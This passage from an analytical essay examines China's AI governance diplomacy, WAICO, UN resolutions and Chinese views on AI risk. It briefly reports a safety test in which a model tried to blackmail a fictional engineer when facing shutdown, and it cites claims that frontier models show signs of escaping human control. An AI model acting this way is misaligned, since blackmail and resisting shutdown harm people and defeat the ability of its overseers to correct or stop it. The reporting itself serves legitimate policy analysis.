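The value of such talks depends partly on how seriously Chinese leaders take the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government had backed China's new AI safety body mainly to take part in international discussions, and that its immediate priority was innovation. Chinese leaders' language has since changed. Arcesati identified Xi's 2026 WAIC speech as the first known instance of Xi speaking about losing control of AI specifically. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as evidence that Beijing is willing to coordinate. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has an interest in finding such evidence, and its memo compiles statements, which are easier to produce than regulation.

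AI developers and regulators in China seem to have been slower to take up the subject. Graylin found that laboratories paid little attention to loss of control and generally treated safety as compliance with rules. Several people at the conference argued that American chip restrictions made this worse by leaving laboratories less computing power for safety tests. Graylin expected talks about preventing cyber, biological and chemical misuse to go further than talks about runaway AI.

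Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, suggested that self-interest could explain Beijing's change of tone. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, Beijing has more reason to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu left open whether action would follow, but thought safety might be one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests overlap. Self-interest might also be a more durable motive than a sincere change of view, since it would last as long as China wanted foreign markets.

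Graylin accepts the critics' account of China's intentions for WAICO but rejects a boycott. The organisation's plans for training, computing power and data closely match a fund that the UN secretary-general has proposed, so the two could work together, and staying away would leave the subject to China. Graylin suggests that outsiders seek observer status and join technical work on evaluation standards. Graylin's model for dealing with an adversary is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies signed while expecting to remain enemies.

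China and the United States agreed in 2026 to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year break. In a September column in Jewish World Review, Catherine Thorbecke argued that the talks could succeed without trust in Beijing, provided each side sees enough of what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Thorbecke also wanted the talks kept separate from economic competition, a separation Drexel doubted China would respect. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* adds a military reason for the talks, which is that the chance of an accidental war grows as armed forces use AI to make decisions faster.

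Some Chinese scientists make nearly the same case. In *Towards China-initiated actions on AI safety and governance*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) express alarm that leading laboratories are racing towards superintelligence without seriously considering how to prevent its dangers, and they call for collective action. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* calls for China and the United States to discuss safety standards and crisis communication while they compete. Neither text makes cooperation conditional on agreement with the rest of China's programme.

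Chinese commentators also cite the prominent Western journal Nature in support of China's role. In January 2026 the Beijing-based World Internet Conference (2026) reported that a Chinese society of science journalists had cited a Nature editorial as saying that China was leading global AI governance. At the same event, Yin Chuanhong, the president of a popular science newspaper, said only that China "aspires to be" a leader. Ding Jie of a Chinese research academy wrote in a letter to the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *A proposed solution for global AI governance* (2026), that Nature had urged the world to engage with the framework China champions. Neither account quotes the journal's words. Both claims also support China less than the commentators suggest, since a country can lead by being the most active, and it is possible to recommend engagement while distrusting China's motives, as Graylin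 does.

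## Where the positions differ and what the evidence shows

Critics and defenders of China argue mostly about its motives, which outsiders can only guess at. Other claims are easier to check. Science and Technology Daily says that the UN has adopted China's ideas, that China takes the dangers of AI seriously, and that its programme includes countries that earlier agreements left out.

### Does UN consensus endorse China's approach?

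In July 2024 Li told the newspaper's readers that the capacity-building resolution embodied the core principles of the Initiative. The resolution had broad support. Yao Xu and colleagues count 143 co-sponsors in a Fudan University report on the first year of the Action Plan, and no government called for a vote. China chose the subject, and the text includes its main concerns, which are the AI divide, help for poorer countries and a central role for the UN.

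The Chinese-led resolution was the General Assembly's second on AI that year. The first, adopted on 21 March, was led by the United States and had 123 co-sponsors, including China. The Associated Press compared the two in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, carried by ABC News. The American resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and for countries to protect personal data, safeguard human rights and monitor AI for risks. Both resolutions are non-binding and passed by consensus.

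Consensus does not mean approval of the sponsor's whole approach. The Assembly adopted resolutions from China and the United States by consensus less than four months apart. Despite their rival approaches, each country joined the consensus on the other's resolution. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did not claim such broad approval. He called the resolutions complementary, described the American one as "more general", and thanked the United States for its "positive role".

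Li's article mentions neither the March resolution nor American support for the July one, though Razdan reported in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* (South China Morning Post) that the United States co-sponsored the Chinese text. Li also called the text the UN's "first-of-its-kind resolution on AI cooperation". This is defensible if "cooperation" means capacity building, but most readers would probably conclude that it was the first UN resolution on AI. The omission of American support is odder, because support from a rival is better evidence of broad appeal than support from a friend. Perhaps that support fitted awkwardly with the complaint about technology barriers, or perhaps a short article built on Chinese official statements just followed them.

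The resolution is also narrower than the Initiative, as it covers only civilian uses of AI. In the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks for restraint in military uses and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The resolution's nearest equivalent to the second position is a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".

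On the day of adoption, Fu applied that milder wording to US investment restrictions. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu told reporters that American actions of this kind did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States evidently read the clause differently, since it had co-sponsored the resolution while its own rule was pending.

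A recorded vote on export controls or exclusive groups would be much better evidence of support for China's position. Membership of WAICO is a partial substitute, since joining an organisation commits a government to more than co-sponsoring a resolution does. By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members, little more than a quarter of the number that co-sponsored the resolution. That share may rise, because treaties take time. A government can also stay out for reasons unrelated to China's ideas.

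So far, the UN record supports a modest version of Li's claim. In 2024 nearly every government was willing to back a leading role for the UN and more help with AI for poorer countries. Even that agreement has weakened now that the US government rejects global governance of AI altogether.

### How much of the programme deals with severe risk?

Severe risks are those that could kill many people or disable a country's essential services, such as an engineered virus, an attack on the power grid or an AI system that its operators cannot stop. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) addresses these risks directly, citing the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong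 responsibility" for safety, including testing.

The Initiative, published two weeks before the Bletchley Declaration, overlaps with it in some areas. Besides its clauses on testing and terrorist misuse, the Initiative calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It is firmer than the Declaration on human control. It says developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", while the Declaration refers to "appropriate human oversight" and treats loss of control as a problem to study. But the Initiative's demands apply to AI in general. It does not single out frontier models or name a catastrophe to prevent, and its system of risk tiers has no stated top tier.

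The positions differ in emphasis. The Declaration's signatories also welcome policies to help developing countries "strengthen AI capacity building", and the text lets each country classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Mao's complaint in the newspaper that existing frameworks mostly serve developed countries is therefore only partly true of the Declaration.

The 2025 Action Plan is more practical about safety than the Initiative. It proposes risk assessments, a testing system, shared information about threats, emergency response and research to make AI easier to explain. These measures could help a regulator spot a dangerous model. Neither the plan nor the Declaration sets a level of danger at which a developer would have to stop.

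WAICO's planned work has less to do with severe risk. Its three tasks are building capacity, matching countries with suppliers of technology, and supporting the UN. Testing models and preventing misuse are not among them, though members could discuss these in the policy exchanges that Xinhua listed under capacity building. Safety is covered only by the general purpose set out in the founding agreement. The promise of no "unnecessary" restrictions leaves room in principle for necessary ones, but Xinhua's report does not explain who would decide which restrictions are necessary. On these terms, WAICO could spread good testing methods, but it could hardly stop a member from releasing a dangerous model.

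The newspaper's own treatment of risk is uneven. Cui's long feature in July 2026 used privacy and algorithmic bias as its examples. The same month, the newspaper also reported on Chinese and foreign scholars discussing the limits of AI's abilities and the minimum conditions for its safety (中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线). The editors do not ignore AI safety, but severe risk has little place in their case for China's diplomacy. For instance, the English version of the commentator article on Xi's speech was Science and Technology Daily's main statement to foreign readers about the speech. It included his call for "secure and controllable" AI but left out his reference to loss of control, which Arcesati had found new.

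### Are Chinese leaders more worried than their programme suggests?

Xi made four points in Shanghai. In the Chinese text printed by People's Daily, the first is about openness and innovation and describes AI as a new engine of economic growth, and the second is about security. Lu pointed out in the DigiChina forum that safety used to come at the end of such speeches, or in a catch-all sentence with other governance topics, and that Xi now wanted an early-warning system.

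Xi also distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. Arcesati thought "inherent" might reflect concern about design flaws in models. But she doubted that Chinese leaders meant what foreign safety researchers mean by alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

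A second essay in that journal, Qiushi, was much less ambiguous. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. This language is stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and makes it hard to argue that the Party's theorists regard such fears as a Western preoccupation. However, the essay has no regulatory force, and WAICO's three tasks were already public when it appeared.

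Chinese scientists have been even more specific. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) reported that leading Chinese and Western researchers signed a joint statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse at a meeting in London that April. The signatories warned that, within a year, groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that now require a state's resources.

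Yao and colleagues devote a part of the Fudan report to such dangers. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4, an American model, tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84 percent of scenarios when facing shutdown. They want governments to agree on red lines for a few intolerable risks, including the loss of control over highly autonomous systems and AI attacks on power grids or financial networks. They would keep rules flexible in most other areas.

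They can also fairly answer anyone who judges China by the agenda of the 2023 Bletchley summit, because Western governments have themselves moved away from it. The later summits in Paris and New Delhi gave safety less prominence, and Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes. The shift towards development extends beyond China. Yao and colleagues describe it without much regret, as a stage in which safety remains a minimum requirement but access to AI gets more attention.

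The most useful evidence would come from Chinese regulators. Schaefer expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish, while Lu described China's current demands on the makers of general-purpose models as modest. A rule that made laboratories test for loss of control and withhold any model that failed would show that the change of language had practical effects, as would a WAICO programme for testing frontier models. Without either, the leadership's worry about severe risk appears mainly in speeches and essays, and only faintly in what China offers other governments.

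### What the newspaper's figures measure

The figure of 118 excluded countries in Mao's column comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN advisory body. The body examined seven initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration and others from the G7 and the G20. By this measure, China was included, through the G20 and Bletchley.

The number therefore reflects membership in a set of mostly small groups in 2024. It does not support the broader claim about 2025 in the Chinese version of Mao's column for Science and Technology Daily. By then, the General Assembly had agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue for all member states, as Yao and colleagues describe.

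The 17.1 percent share of model downloads appears to come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which studied Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The paper put Chinese developers slightly ahead of American developers, who had 15.8 percent, over the year to August 2025. The figure was almost a year old when Cui used it for "the past year" in July 2026. It is also weak evidence about inclusion, because one engineer or automated system can download a model many times, and the global total does not show how many downloads came from poor countries.

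Models that local teams have adapted are better evidence. According to Yao and colleagues, Ugandan developers used Alibaba's Qwen 3 to build Sunflower, which covers 31 of the country's languages and is meant for public services, health care and schools. A national AI programme in Singapore switched from an American model to Qwen for a system that handles South-East Asian languages and runs on consumer devices. Singapore is rich, but its neighbours can use the system too. In both cases, local developers decided what to build, which is close to what the newspaper promises open-source AI will allow.

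Mao's figure of more than 40 countries for the weather-warning system MAZU matches the number that Yao and colleagues give for countries using it through the cloud. They count only seven countries where it had been installed by April 2026, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands. Cloud access may work well for issuing flood warnings, but it leaves a country more dependent on a foreign service than a system its own weather office can run.

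### What 5,000 training places amount to

According to the English edition, China promised 5,000 places over five years, or 1,000 a year. An even split among the 118 countries would give each about eight places a year, or about 42 over the whole period, but some countries would receive more and others none. The newspaper does not specify how long the courses will last.

The places may be similar to those at China's third workshop on AI capacity building, which 38 people from 21 countries attended in Shanghai in October 2025. The workshop was aimed at government officials, covered governance, ethics, industry and education, and included visits to research institutes and companies. China would have to run about 26 workshops of that size every year to fill 1,000 places.

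Forty-two officials who understand AI could be valuable to a small country, whose regulator might employ fewer people than that. They would be enough to draft a law or question a supplier's claims, but building and maintaining a national AI industry also takes engineers, electricity and computing power.

Chinese companies may train more people than the government does. Huawei alone has agreed to train 20,000 young people in Peru, four times as many as the state has pledged to train across the developing world. This makes the Chinese offer larger than the newspaper's figure, but it also strengthens Schaefer's point about dependence, because people who learn on one company's equipment may well buy it later. Yao and colleagues admit that some Chinese platforms and projects are still unproven in operation. Judging the training would require knowing what participants were doing a few years later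 and whether they could choose and run systems from other suppliers.

### How far WAICO has got

Other outlets besides the newspaper's English edition announced the organisation too early. On 17 July, Xinhua wrote of WAICO's "establishment" under a headline about its creation. Abroad, the headline of Stan (2026), *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, also described the organisation as already founded, although the summary below it correctly described a treaty to establish the body. The day before Xi's announcement, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) had used the future tense, saying that WAICO "will be" an independent organisation.

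The agreement covers WAICO's structure, membership and decision-making, according to the Xinhua report that Science and Technology Daily reprinted on 19 July. Dominica signed it on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). That brought the total to 37 signatories, and by November there were 38.

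The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), which acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions, approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it. Yicai also quoted him as promising to push for WAICO to begin operating. On 15 November, Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) praised China for acting in under four months but still referred to the organisation as being set up. At the start of December 2026, the safest description of WAICO is a body not yet in operation, with a signed treaty that its host has ratified.

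WAICO's membership helps the newspaper's case because it includes governments that were missing from the Bletchley summit. Xinhua and Yicai together name 13 founders besides China, and only Indonesia among them took part in the summit. But WAICO cannot yet represent all 118 excluded countries. At most 35 of them, fewer than a third, have signed. This count leaves out China, Russia and Indonesia, which belong to the G20 and so are not among the 118.

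Signing also gives a government less than the newspaper implies when it talks of a seat at the table. Members are supposed to be equals, but how equal they are in practice will depend largely on who funds the organisation, who appoints its head and whether a small country can put a subject on the agenda against China's wishes. If Togo or Laos could get WAICO to pay for computing equipment from a supplier outside China, that would be good evidence for the newspaper's claim about inclusion.
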